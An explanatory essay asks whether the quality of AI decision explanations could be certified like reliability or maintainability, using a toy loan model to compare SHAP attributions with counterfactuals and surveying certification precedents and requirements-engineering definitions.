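# Can explanation quality become a certifiable nonfunctional requirement for AI systems?

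## What an explanation of an AI decision is, and what certifying it would mean

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a system gave its output, in a form that a person can follow. Banks, universities and employers use machine-learning systems to help decide who gets a loan, a place or an interview. Applicants who are turned down often want to know why, as do the staff who work with the systems and the regulators who oversee them. Software can generate explanations automatically in several formats, but different formats can give different reasons for the same decision. It is therefore an engineering question as much as a legal one whether a buyer can specify how good an explanation has to be, and whether an independent body can test and certify it, as happens with other qualities of a product.

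### Requirements, assessments and certificates

Engineers separate what a system must do (accept an application, compute a score, send a letter) from how well it must do it, and they call demands of the second kind nonfunctional requirements. SEBoK's *Non-Functional Requirements* (2025), an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, lists availability, reliability, maintainability, safety and security as typical cases. A catalogue of such qualities published jointly by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC (2023) defines reliability as the capability to perform specified functions without interruptions and failures, under specified conditions and for a specified period. It defines maintainability as the capability of a product to be modified effectively and efficiently by its intended maintainers.

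A requirement of this kind is easy to state but may be impossible to check until someone rewrites it. In *On Non-Functional Requirements*, Glinz gives a security example, "The system shall prevent any unauthorized access to the customer data", which nobody could measure as written. Glinz then makes it measurable by requiring the probability of successful unauthorised access to be below 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000). Such a limit is a fit criterion, the measurable condition that decides whether a system has met a requirement. Engineers agree on the units for speed and volume, but Glinz observes that for most other qualities the people involved must first agree on how to measure them.

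The next step is conformity assessment, which shows that a product, process or service fulfils the requirements specified for it, through means such as testing, inspection and audit. ISO/IEC (2020), the field's standard vocabulary, also sorts assessments by who carries them out. A company can assess its own product and issue a declaration, a customer can check what it is about to buy, or a body independent of both can do the work. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. For seven categories of high-risk system, the European Commission's *Article 43* page requires the provider to carry out the assessment itself, under a procedure "based on internal control".

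Certification is stricter because it requires an independent body to state in writing, after an assessment, that a product meets stated requirements. ISO's *Conformity assessment* page calls this "written assurance". The assurance covers only the requirements in its stated scope and is not in itself a legal guarantee. The certifying body can also suspend or withdraw it when the product stops meeting the requirements. This matters for AI because a lender, for example, may retrain its model long after the assessment.

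### Explainability, transparency and interpretability

People use these three words almost interchangeably. In a draft technical specification on the subject, ISO/IEC (2025) concedes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field but defines each word separately. Explainability is the property of a system that lets a given audience understand the reasons for its behaviour. The audience must be specified because a system may be explainable to the engineer who built it and to nobody else. Transparency means that appropriate information about a system reaches the people concerned. This information can be about data sources, design choices, performance or limitations, so a lender could publish all of it without explaining a single refusal.

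In the draft, interpretability means intrinsic interpretability, a property a model has when a person can read the criteria and the decision process from its structure. Access to the model isn't enough, because nobody can read a decision process from a file of millions of parameters, even if the file is open to everyone. For models like that, developers resort to post-hoc explanations, which they compute after training by analysing the model.

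Software engineers already count explainability among the nonfunctional requirements. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) treats it as a crucial one that developers must consider during development, although there are competing definitions of it. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) notes that engineers find the requirement hard to specify precisely, and that it has to stay verifiable even though it describes communication with a user.

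### A refused loan

A toy model makes it possible to check explanations by hand. Suppose that a lender looks at three facts about an applicant, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

- A, a missed payment
- B, high debt
- C, a short credit history

The model computes a refusal score

s = 0.1 + 0.5 × (A or B) + 0.3 × ((A or B) and C)

and refuses the loan if s is above 0.5. An applicant with a clean file scores 0.1. A missed payment or high debt adds 0.5, and having both adds no more than having one. A short credit history adds 0.3, but only for someone who already has at least one of the other two problems. Now take an applicant with all three. Her score is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.9, and the model refuses her.

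Anyone can read this model's formula, so nobody really needs a post-hoc explanation of the model. This makes it a useful test case, because explanations can be compared with the formula.

One common answer to her "why?" is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It is based on Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score. *The Explanation Game* (2019) notes that the reference is typically either the model's average output or its output for a chosen baseline input. If the baseline is an applicant with all three facts absent, who scores 0.1, the attributions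 must add up to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

One way to divide it is to start from the baseline, switch the facts on one at a time, and record how much each one raises the score. The amounts depend on the order. A missed payment adds 0.5 if it comes first, but nothing if it comes after high debt. SHAP therefore averages each fact's contribution over all possible orders, which number six for three facts.

| Order of switching on | A adds | B adds | C adds |
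|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A, C, B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C, A, B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the fifth row, the short credit history comes first and adds nothing, because it has no effect on its own. The missed payment then adds its own 0.5 plus the 0.3 for the short history. The explanation is each factor's average contribution: 0.3 for the missed payment, 0.3 for high debt and 0.2 for the short credit history.

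With many features nobody lists the orders. The general formula groups them by the set S of features that come before feature i. If v(S) is the score with only the features in S switched on, and M is the number of features, the attribution of i is the sum, over every set S that leaves i out, of

|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × (v(S with i) − v(S)).

The fraction is the share of orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before i. For the missed payment, the four terms are 1/3 × 0.5 (nothing before it), 1/6 × 0 (high debt before it), 1/6 × 0.8 (short history before it) and 1/3 × 0 (both before it). They again add up to 0.3.

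Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division has three properties together. The attributions and the reference add up to the score (local accuracy). A missing feature gets zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, its attribution does not fall (consistency). The proof does not by itself settle which attribution is correct because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, it takes v as given, and somebody has to choose v.

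The choice can change which fact the explanation ranks first. The first calculation treated a fact that was not yet switched on as absent. Suppose we instead treat it as unknown and average over both possibilities, assuming that half of all applicants have each of the three facts, independently of one another. The reference is now the average score, 0.5875. The same procedure gives 0.0875 each to the missed payment and the high debt, and 0.1375 to the short credit history. The short credit history has moved from last place to first, although the applicant, the model and the method are unchanged.

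### Naming a change instead

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that rejects an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. They define the ideal counterfactual as the one that changes the input values as little as possible. Counterfactuals appealed to them in large part because the recipient doesn't need to understand how the model works internally.

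For the toy lender, we measure the size of a counterfactual by how many facts it changes. Clearing either the missed payment or the high debt alone leaves the score at 0.9. Clearing the short credit history alone lowers it to 0.6, which is still a refusal, and clearing one of the other two facts as well leaves it at 0.6. Clearing both the missed payment and the high debt lowers the score to 0.1, and the model accepts. The smallest counterfactual is therefore that she would have got the loan if she had neither a missed payment nor high debt.

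In the first attribution, the missed payment has the joint-highest number, 0.3, so an applicant who reads it will naturally suppose that clearing the missed payment would help, but it would not change her score. The short credit history is the only fact whose removal would lower the score by itself, yet it has the smallest number. The arithmetic is correct, because SHAP credits the missed payment for its effect in the orders where high debt is still absent, even though this applicant has high debt. She probably wanted to know what to do next, whereas SHAP calculates how to divide 0.8 among the facts.

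A counterfactual's "smallest" change depends on a measure of distance, which Wachter and colleagues leave open. They also warn that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one, because some facts are easier to change than others. She can pay down a debt, but she can't go back and make a missed payment on time. As long as the missed payment stays on her file, her score cannot fall below 0.6, so the counterfactual, though accurate, gives her nothing to act on for now.

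### What "good" could mean

Which explanation is better depends on what she wants it for. Wachter and colleagues list three aims: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what would lead to a different result. All three depend on four qualities that an assessor might try to test, which together are called "explanation quality".

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does for a given input. Whether "missed payment, 0.3" is faithful depends on the test. It passes if the numbers only have to add up to the applicant's score (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9), but fails if removing the missed payment has to change the score by 0.3. An assessor also has to decide whether faithfulness is compulsory. The ISO/IEC draft accepts as an explanation either the grounds on which a system decided or a "justification", meaning information sufficient for the decision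 whether or not it played any part. High debt alone gives a score of 0.6, which is enough for a refusal, so a letter that mentioned only high debt could qualify as an explanation.

Informativeness is a different requirement, met when the explanation tells her something about the model's behaviour beyond the fact that it refused her. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, regard this as a minimal requirement for a useful explanation. In the toy case, three yes-or-no facts make eight possible applicants, and the refusal reveals the model's answer for one of them. The counterfactual reveals that the model accepts a second. If the lender also vouches that no smaller change would have worked, she knows that the model refuses the three applicants who differ from her in a single fact. She then knows five of the eight answers, though few real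 models have only eight possible inputs.

An explanation is comprehensible if its intended audience understands it correctly. Showing this requires a test of understanding; asking people whether they feel well informed is not enough. For example, a test could check whether someone who has read the attributions predicts that clearing the missed payment leaves her at 0.9. Counterfactuals can be misread too. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old whose bank advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save for two years and assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34, although the explanation does not guarantee this.

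Finally, usefulness is whether people do the task better with the explanation than without it. For example, the applicant might get a loan sooner, or be more likely to notice that a debt on her file belongs to someone else. Measuring this requires comparing people who have the explanation with people who don't. An explanation can do well on one quality and badly on another. For example, a letter with the lender's formula printed on it would be perfectly faithful, but most applicants would get nothing out of it.

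Suppose the lender gives an independent assessor its model and the letter it sent to this applicant. To certify that the explanation in the letter is good enough, the assessor would have to decide which quality the certificate covers before testing anything. The assessor would then need what any certifiable requirement needs: a definition, a valid and repeatable measurement, a justified pass mark, resistance to gaming, and the authority and access to do the checking.

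## What makes reliability and maintainability certifiable

Certification is easiest to understand for reliability, because an assessor can count failures. The software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency acts only when another part of the plant gets into a dangerous state. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider the probability of failure on demand a suitable measure for this kind of system. Other systems need other measures, such as failures per hour for software that is in control all the time.

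### The demonstration test

Suppose the requirement is a failure probability of at most 0.001 per demand, and an assessor wants to be 95% confident that the software meets it. If p is the true probability of failure, the software handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The assessor needs an n so large that software exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of getting through:

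(1 − 0.001)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, so the software has to handle 2,995 demands without failing. An assessor who decides in advance to tolerate one failure needs about 4,740 demands.

Even software twice as reliable as required, with a failure probability of 0.0005, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 demands without a failure. Developers therefore need a comfortable margin over the requirement before they submit software for testing. EDF Energy uses statistical testing for its British nuclear plants, and the University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* presents the results as evidence for licensing.

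The figure of 2,995 holds only if the test demands resemble the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability is a property of a product in a particular environment, and that nobody can calculate software's reliability in one environment from tests in another. A fix may also introduce a new fault, so the failure-free demands from before the fix provide little evidence that the repaired software is reliable.

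### The five conditions

The reactor example already contains what a certifiable requirement needs:

1. A definition that settles what counts as a failure, so that two people who look at the same output agree.
2. A measurement that is valid (the number tracks the quality itself) and repeatable (a second assessor gets roughly the same number).
3. A pass mark that somebody can justify.
4. Resistance to gaming, so that the developer can't raise the score without improving the quality.
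5. An assessor with the authority to refuse a certificate and enough access to know when to refuse it.

The third condition is easy to underrate. Civil airliners must keep catastrophic failures below 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini translate this limit into roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They find the limit reasonable because one aircraft carries many critical systems. To prevent gaming, the assessor draws the test demands at random and keeps them from the developer, who could otherwise tune the software to those 2,995 cases.

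An independent body can certify any quality that meets all five conditions, so it can certify explanation quality if explanation quality meets them. A quality that falls short on one condition may still be certifiable, because certifiers often measure a proxy that is easier to measure than the quality itself. They do this even for reliability once the requirement is strict enough.

### Where testing runs out

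A lower permitted failure probability requires more test demands, about 30,000 for 0.0001 and about three billion for one in a billion. For software that runs continuously, testing is measured in operating time instead. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testing one copy until it first failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years.

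Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit in a different way in the same year. They modelled an observer who starts with no opinion about the software and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it then survives another t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so the software must run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure before the observer can give it even odds of surviving a billion more. In their view, better statistics wouldn't help because there is too little evidence.

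Certifiers therefore also look at how the developer built the software. Test results are product evidence, while records of design methods, reviews and coding practice are process evidence. Process evidence supports less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini imagine a development method that has succeeded on all n of its past projects. An observer with no prior opinion should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, this still leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the new system misses its target. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and there is no convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

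Aviation authorities certify airliners on this basis anyway. The guidance on airborne software that Littlewood and Strigini quote contains guidelines on good practice instead of numerical error rates, on the ground that no available method gives trustworthy results at the required level. Littlewood and Strigini object that the certifier in effect requires a very low failure probability and then accepts evidence that cannot establish it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that similarly, and explicitly, does not endorse methods for predicting reliability from development data. *Design for Validation* quotes the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority as admitting, when the authority certified the Airbus A320, that it could not fully verify the software.

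By contrast, British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, however good the developer, so plants that needed higher reliability had to have separate safety mechanisms.

Few people would hold a lender's refusal letters to a one-in-a-billion standard. An assessor could probably run 2,995 old applications through the lender's software in an afternoon. The first condition would be harder to meet, because somebody would have to decide whether each of the 2,995 explanations had failed.

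### Maintainability, in machines and in code

An assessor can measure a machine's maintainability directly by planting a set of faults, giving the machine to trained technicians with the specified tools and manuals, and timing the repairs. The requirement might be a mean repair time of at most 30 minutes.

ISO/IEC defines maintainability in terms of modification by the intended maintainers, so software could be tested in a similar way, by timing programmers as they make a set of changes. But the test would be expensive, and the result would depend heavily on which programmers and changes the assessor picked. TÜViT, a German certification body, instead assesses maintainability from the source code, in a scheme with the Software Improvement Group (SIG), a Dutch consultancy. Baggen, Schill and Visser, who each worked for one of the two companies, describe the scheme in *Standardized Code Quality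 Benchmarking for Improving Software Maintainability* (2010).

SIG's tools measure properties of the code, such as its size, duplicated lines, the complexity of its units (the smallest pieces that can run separately) and the coupling between its modules. Thresholds then convert each measurement into a rating of one to five stars. In one version of the model, a five-star rating for duplication required at most 3% duplicated lines, four stars at most 5%, three stars at most 10% and two stars at most 20%.

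To rate complexity, SIG counts the independent paths through each unit of code and classes the unit's risk as moderate for 11 to 20 paths, high for 21 to 50, and very high for more than 50. To get three stars, a system can have at most 40% of its code in the moderate band, 10% in the high band and none in the very high band. A system with 35%, 8% and 0% in those bands therefore gets three stars, but it would drop to two if another 1% of its code were in the very high band.

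Next, SIG averages the property ratings into ratings for several aspects of maintainability. Changeability, for example, is the average of duplication, unit complexity and module coupling, so ratings of three, two and four would give it three stars. The overall rating is the average of the aspect ratings. As of 2010, a TÜViT certificate required at least two stars on every aspect and three overall.

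SIG sets the thresholds from a benchmark of other people's software. According to Baggen and colleagues, the top 5% of benchmark systems get five stars on a property, the next 30% four, the next 30% three, the next 30% two and the last 5% one. Three stars is therefore the market average, as Software Improvement Group's *Maintainability Model 2024 update* (2024) confirms. SIG recalibrates the thresholds at least once a year with newer systems, so unchanged code can lose a star when other software improves. This is a weaker justification than the one for aircraft, because a buyer learns how the system compares with others but must decide whether average is good enough.

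Baggen and colleagues cite a study of open-source software in which defects were fixed faster in systems with higher star ratings. This is the right kind of evidence for whether the ratings track maintainability, since it connects the code metrics with the work of actual maintainers. But it is only a correlation, and a well-run project may both write tidier code and fix its bugs sooner.

Critics say the field as a whole has too little of this evidence. *Evaluating Thresholds for Object-Oriented Software Metrics* (Filó, Bigonha and Ferreira, 2024) quotes an earlier review, which concluded that many studies still had to validate their thresholds against the qualities they stand for. An older complaint is that complexity metrics mostly measure size. TÜViT has also backed two different proxies for the same quality. The second, developed with the Dutch firm TIOBE, uses five metrics of its own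 and grades software from A to F.

Developers can game the proxy. In the version of the model with the thresholds above, a line counted as duplicated only if it belonged to a block of more than six lines that recurred word for word. A developer could therefore remove the duplication from the count by renaming the variables in each copy, but anyone who found a bug in that block would still have to fix it in every copy. SIG also publishes guidance on what to improve to reach a four-star certificate, according to Software Improvement Group's *Supporting leading standards and regulations*. Much of that advice may well produce better code, but a developer who cares only about the certificate can also use it to target the rating.

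The scheme does better on access and authority. The developer sends its complete source code to SIG's laboratory, where one employee runs the evaluation and another checks it. TÜViT then decides whether to issue the certificate. The evaluation is not fully independent, because SIG designed the model and also sells advice on code quality. In at least one case, TÜViT (2022) issued the certificate under a programme it labels "non-accredited", which means that no outside accreditation body backed the programme.

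Each certificate covers a named version of a product. TÜV NORD's *List of maintainable IT products*, from TÜViT's parent group, has separate entries for versions 1.0 and 1.1 of one platform. It includes nine certificates whose holders agreed to publication, and all but one had expired by December 2026. A lender that retrains its model every few months would need a new certificate each time, or a scheme that covers the changes in advance.

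### Usability and readability

Software maintainability depends on people but is certified without testing any, whereas usability is tested with users directly. ISO 9241-11 defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. An assessor recruits such users, gives them tasks, and records how many succeed, how long they take and how satisfied they are. ISO/IEC 25062 provides a common format for reporting the participants, tasks, conditions and results, so that a buyer can judge or repeat the test. Neither standard sets a pass mark, so the buyer or regulator has to choose one.

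The reactor formula also applies to user tests. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the intended users can complete a task, an assessor needs 0.9^n ≤ 0.05, which requires 29 participants who all succeed. Smaller tests with a few failures are much less conclusive. If 18 out of 20 participants succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 68% to 99%. The participants must also resemble the real users, just as the test demands must resemble real demands. User tests of explanations can follow the same design.

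US insurance law takes a cheaper route to a similar goal. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) drafts model laws for the states, and the NAIC's *Life and Health Insurance Policy Language Simplification Model Act* (1995) sets a minimum score for policies on the Flesch reading-ease test:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores are supposed to mean easier text. The NAIC gives the model act's minimum as 40. Florida Statutes' *Readable language in insurance policies* sets a minimum of 45, and Maine Revised Statutes' *Minimum policy language simplification standards* sets one of 50. People in Maine seem unlikely to need easier policies than people in Florida, and the numbers alone don't explain the difference.

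Anyone with a calculator can repeat the measurement, but that doesn't make it valid. An invented clause could read, "The cap in Part B is the sum in Part A. The sum in Part A is the cap in Part B." It has two sentences, 22 words and 22 syllables, so its readability score is 206.8 − 11.2 − 84.6, or about 111, more than twice Maine's minimum. Yet the clause is circular, so no reader could learn from it what the insurer will pay. The formula doesn't account for word order, so reversing the words in each sentence wouldn't change the score. "Your insurance covers accidental damage to television and computer equipment" is clear but scores −6, because its ten words have 24 syllables.

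An insurer can game the score with very little effort. Splitting every 30-word sentence into two of 15 words adds 1.015 × 15, or about 15 points. That would raise a policy from 35, a failing score in all three places, to 50, which is enough to pass in all of them, without changing any words.

Florida's legislators evidently didn't trust the score alone, since the same section requires policies to avoid unnecessarily obscure words, a requirement with no numerical measure. Policies remain hard to read. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC Takes on Readability of Insurance Policies* reports that more than half of the states had long had readability standards when Maryland's acting insurance commissioner told a meeting that her own staff struggled with the water-damage provisions in homeowners' policies.

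### How strictly the precedents meet the conditions

Only reliability at moderate levels comes close to meeting all five conditions outright.

| Precedent | Definition | Measurement | Pass mark | Resistance to gaming | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, 0.001 per demand | Met | Met, if test demands match real use | Met, if it follows from the consequences of failure | Met, if the test cases stay secret | Met |
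| Reliability, 10⁻⁹ per hour | Met | Largely by proxy: process evidence | Met | Partly: good records do not guarantee good software | Met |
| Software maintainability | Met | By proxy: code metrics | By comparison with the market | Weak | Mostly met, in a voluntary scheme |
| Usability | Met for stated users, goals and context | Met, with enough representative participants | Left to the buyer or regulator | Depends on who picks the tasks and participants | Depends on the buyer or regulator |
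| Readability | By proxy: the formula stands in for it | Repeatable, with weak validity | Set by law, and varies by state | Very weak | Met: insurers may not issue a policy that fails |

It would be unfair to demand more of explanation quality than certifiers demand of airliner software. Assessors may measure explanation quality by a proxy if researchers have shown that the two at least correlate, as they have for maintainability. Assessors may set the pass mark by comparing systems, although it would be better to base it on the harm a bad explanation does.

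Readability is too low a bar. States enforce Flesch scores for insurance policies, so certification in the narrow sense is clearly possible, but a policyholder who relies on the score can still get a policy she can't understand. An explanation score with no better link to what applicants understand, or to what the model does, would be just as easy to certify and would protect applicants just as little.

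## How explainability is written as a requirement

Requirements engineers have done most of the work on the first of the five conditions, a definition, for explanations. They turn what people want from a system into statements that developers can build and test against. Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) observed in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* that it is often unclear what people mean when they demand explainability. Their long-term aim was a standardised process for certifying explainability.

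### A definition with variables

Köhl and colleagues define explainability relative to several variables, which somebody has to fill in for each system. As *In Terms of Explainability* reproduces the definition, a system is explainable if some means can produce, in a given context, an explanation of a given phenomenon with respect to a given aspect, for a given target group. An explanation is information that makes any representative of the group understand that aspect when she processes it in that context. For the toy lender, the variables could take these values:

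- The phenomenon, which the literature calls the explanandum, is the refusal of one applicant. It could also be the lender's general policy, which needs a different explanation.
- The aspect is what she wants to understand about the refusal. If she wants to know how the three facts share responsibility for her score, the attributions of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 are one answer. If she wants to know what would have reversed the decision, she needs the counterfactual.
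- The target group is refused applicants. For the lender's engineers, the formula would be enough.
- The context is a letter that she reads at home. The same words may be useless if someone reads them out over the phone in a minute.
- The means is whatever produces the explanation, such as the software that writes the letter or a clerk who calls her.

The last variable affects what a certificate has to cover. *Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022) describes a medical system whose findings only a doctor can interpret. The patient understands the result if the doctor passes the explanation on, so the system could count as explainable. But it fails a requirement that the system explain itself to the patient. A lender that relied on its clerks to pass on explanations would need a certificate that covered their training as well as the software.

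In *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, Bohlender and Köhl (2019) explain that the definition refers to a "representative" of the group because one driver who can't read maps should not disqualify an explanation that works for the average driver. The definition therefore considers only people with the knowledge and abilities characteristic of the group. This is sensible, but it lets a lender excuse every bad result by saying that whoever misunderstood the letter was not representative. An assessor would have to decide who counts as representative before anyone reads a letter.

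Bohlender and Köhl suggest telling real understanding from the feeling of it by looking at what people can do after an explanation, for example whether an engineer can find and fix a bug. But they note that an engineer who is given the finished fix can repair the bug without understanding it. Similarly, a letter that said only "apply again in March" might get our applicant her loan without helping her understand the decision.

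### From the output to the audience

International standards have also begun to define explainability in terms of a particular audience. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard on AI terminology, defines it as the property of expressing the important factors behind a system's results in a way humans can understand. TS 6254, the 2025 specification on explainability, instead requires the system to enable "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for its behaviour.

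Under the older definition, an assessor can do most of the work at a desk, without recruiting anybody. She checks that the letter names the important factors and judges whether the wording is plain. A letter with the three attributions would probably pass. The definition doesn't specify which factors are important or which humans have to understand them.

With the newer definition, she can't reach a verdict from the letter alone, because the definition concerns the letter's effect on the reader. She needs members of the named audience, a comprehension test and a pass mark. The same letter may pass with loan officers and fail with applicants. A result may also go out of date while the software stays the same, for instance if the lender starts to serve recent immigrants who have never seen a credit file. The older definition therefore allows an easy measurement of doubtful validity, rather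 like the Flesch score, while the newer one requires something closer to a usability test. The extra work seems justified, since the purpose of the letter is to help the applicant understand.

### Function or quality?

Engineers disagree about whether explainability is a nonfunctional requirement. *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement* (Habiba, Bogner and Wagner, 2024) classes it as functional, drawing on the perspectives of the law, end users and machine-learning engineers. The loan example supports this view. "Send a letter with reasons whenever the model refuses an applicant" describes something the software does, so a developer has to build a component for it and a tester can check whether the letter went out. *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems* (Bersani, Camilli and colleagues) treats explainability as nonfunctional, but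 it also includes requirements of this kind, such as requiring the system to measure the relevant factors while it runs.

On the other side, Chazette and Schneider (2020), in *Explainability as a non-functional requirement*, regard explanations as the way developers put explainability into practice. On this view, the letter is one way to make the lender's decisions understandable, and there may be better ones. *From Quality Properties to Practice* distinguishes three responses to a user who needs an explanation: reply to the user, build an explanation into the application, or change the system so that the user no longer needs one. The lender could choose the third by switching to a rule short enough to print on the application form, but this would not count toward meeting a requirement that only calls for a letter.

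Groen, Deters and colleagues take a third position in a magazine article for requirements engineers. They group explainability with accessibility and sustainability as a "cross-cutting" quality, which reflects needs people have across many systems.

Splitting the requirement in two resolves part of the dispute. Sending the applicant a letter is a functional requirement, which a lender either meets or doesn't, while explaining the refusal well is a nonfunctional requirement that needs a fit criterion, meaning a measurable test of whether it has been met. A certificate for explanation quality has to cover the second requirement, because a lender could meet the first with an unintelligible letter.

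### What explanations cost elsewhere

Better explanations can make other qualities of a system worse. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 papers and found 57 qualities that explainability may affect, then discussed the results with seven specialists, mostly academics. Many of the effects are positive, such as helping developers find bugs and auditors notice mistakes. Explanations can either help or harm some qualities, including privacy, security and usability, and the paper lists only harm for trade secrets.

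The toy lender shows how that harm could arise. Because the letter to our applicant says that no smaller change would have worked, it reveals five of the model's eight decisions. Suppose she compares letters with a man whose only problem is a missed payment. His letter reveals two more: the lender refuses people like him and accepts people with a clean file. A third letter, to someone whose only problem is high debt, reveals the eighth. Together, the three refused applicants now know every decision the model can make, although the lender never published its formula. Real models have far too many possible inputs for three letters to reveal everything, but each accurate letter still reveals something about the model's decisions.

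People who build AI systems also worry that explainability conflicts with other requirements. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. Nine practitioners said they had to trade explainability against security or privacy. One described a system for detecting fraudulent car insurance claims, where explaining in detail why a claim looked suspicious could teach fraudsters to avoid detection. Seven mentioned a loss of accuracy, and six mentioned a loss of performance or a drain on resources. These are the practitioners' impressions, not measurements, and the 2021 catalogue lists both positive and negative effects on accuracy, since explanations can help developers improve a model.

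A requirement for explanations therefore needs to be specified alongside the requirements it may conflict with. If the lender's specification sets a pass mark for its letters but omits confidentiality, its developers will have to decide for themselves how to balance explanation against confidentiality.

### What engineers do in practice

The interviews suggest that few companies write such specifications. When asked to define explainability, some participants talked about trust and transparency, others about understanding decisions, debugging models or avoiding bias. The study records no standard practice for eight of the 14, although two of them use SHAP. Ten said they found it hard to explain their systems to people without technical training, and seven complained that there was no standard approach. The sample is small and mostly German, but it includes people who work on AI for insurance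 and cars, where one might expect the most formal practice.

Requirements engineers have assembled a quality model from the literature that divides explainability into ten aspects. It includes 35 metrics and questionnaires for user studies, a pool of 69 questions, and 22 heuristics that experts can apply without recruiting users. Its developers have tried it in a small study with practitioners and researchers. A development team can pick the measures that suit its product, but this choice is a problem for a certifier because two assessors who pick different measures may reach different verdicts on the same letter.

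*From Quality Properties to Practice* collected 24 desirable properties of well-worded requirements from the literature and checked them in interviews with three software developers. The study dropped three properties that overlapped with others and had 20 practitioners rate the remaining 21. It kept ten, including unambiguity, verifiability and completeness, and attached an instruction to each. For verifiability, the instruction is to specify measurable criteria and avoid terms such as "user-friendly".

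Correctness was among the properties that practitioners most often put in their top five, but the guideline omits it because nobody can tell whether a requirement matches what people need just by reading it. The guideline omits orientation towards the audience for a similar reason. An engineer could therefore follow all ten instructions and still specify an explanation that people don't need, or aim it at the wrong audience.

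The team also built the guideline into a writing tool that uses the language model GPT-4o-mini. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool, and their average time fell from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Since everyone wrote by hand first, practice may account for some of the gain. Eighteen developers then rated the requirements, and the two sets did not differ significantly in quality. The requirement they rated hardest to implement came from the tool, even though the tool had the instruction about measurable criteria. It called for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface "easier to understand", without specifying which parts were difficult or how anyone could check for an improvement.

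*In Terms of Explainability* combines four earlier definitions of explainability and makes two changes that matter to an assessor. First, an explanation only has to contribute measurably to understanding, whereas Köhl and colleagues required it to produce understanding. An assessor could check this by comparing readers with and without the letter, though a tiny improvement would pass unless somebody sets a minimum. Second, the information must be "provably correct", meaning that it follows from correct models of the system and its surroundings. The paper supports these changes with two invented traffic scenarios, one about a rerouted commuter and the other about an ambulance driver at a junction, and reports no test on users.

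In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026, though the text seems to be several years older), Sheh and Monteath think the application determines whether an explanation must be correct. If a service robot surprises its owner, they would accept a plausible story that the owner can follow instead of the true one. For investigations and legal compliance, they require information from the process that actually made the decision. A refused loan belongs in this second group, at least where the applicant may want to contest it.

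### Rewriting "the system shall be explainable"

Bersani and colleagues provide a template for a testable requirement, Q ≥ ε, where Q measures the explanation's quality and ε is a threshold chosen by the people who receive the explanation. In one of their examples, a nurse who works alongside a hospital robot rates a sample of its explanations from 1 to 5, and the robot passes if the average is above 4. Her ratings measure whether she likes the explanations, but Bohlender and Köhl warn that liking an explanation is not the same as understanding it.

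Their other example measures agreement. Several programs explain the same event, and Q is 1 − σ, where σ is the spread of their answers. The threshold is 0.9, though even perfect agreement would not show that the answers were right. The two SHAP calculations for the refused applicant gave her missed payment 0.3 with one reference and 0.0875 with the other. If σ is the standard deviation, it is about 0.106, so Q is 0.894 and the explanations fail. If σ is the variance, as Bersani and colleagues call it, it is about 0.011, so Q is 0.989 and the explanations pass. Bersani and colleagues do warn that the spread needs a careful definition.

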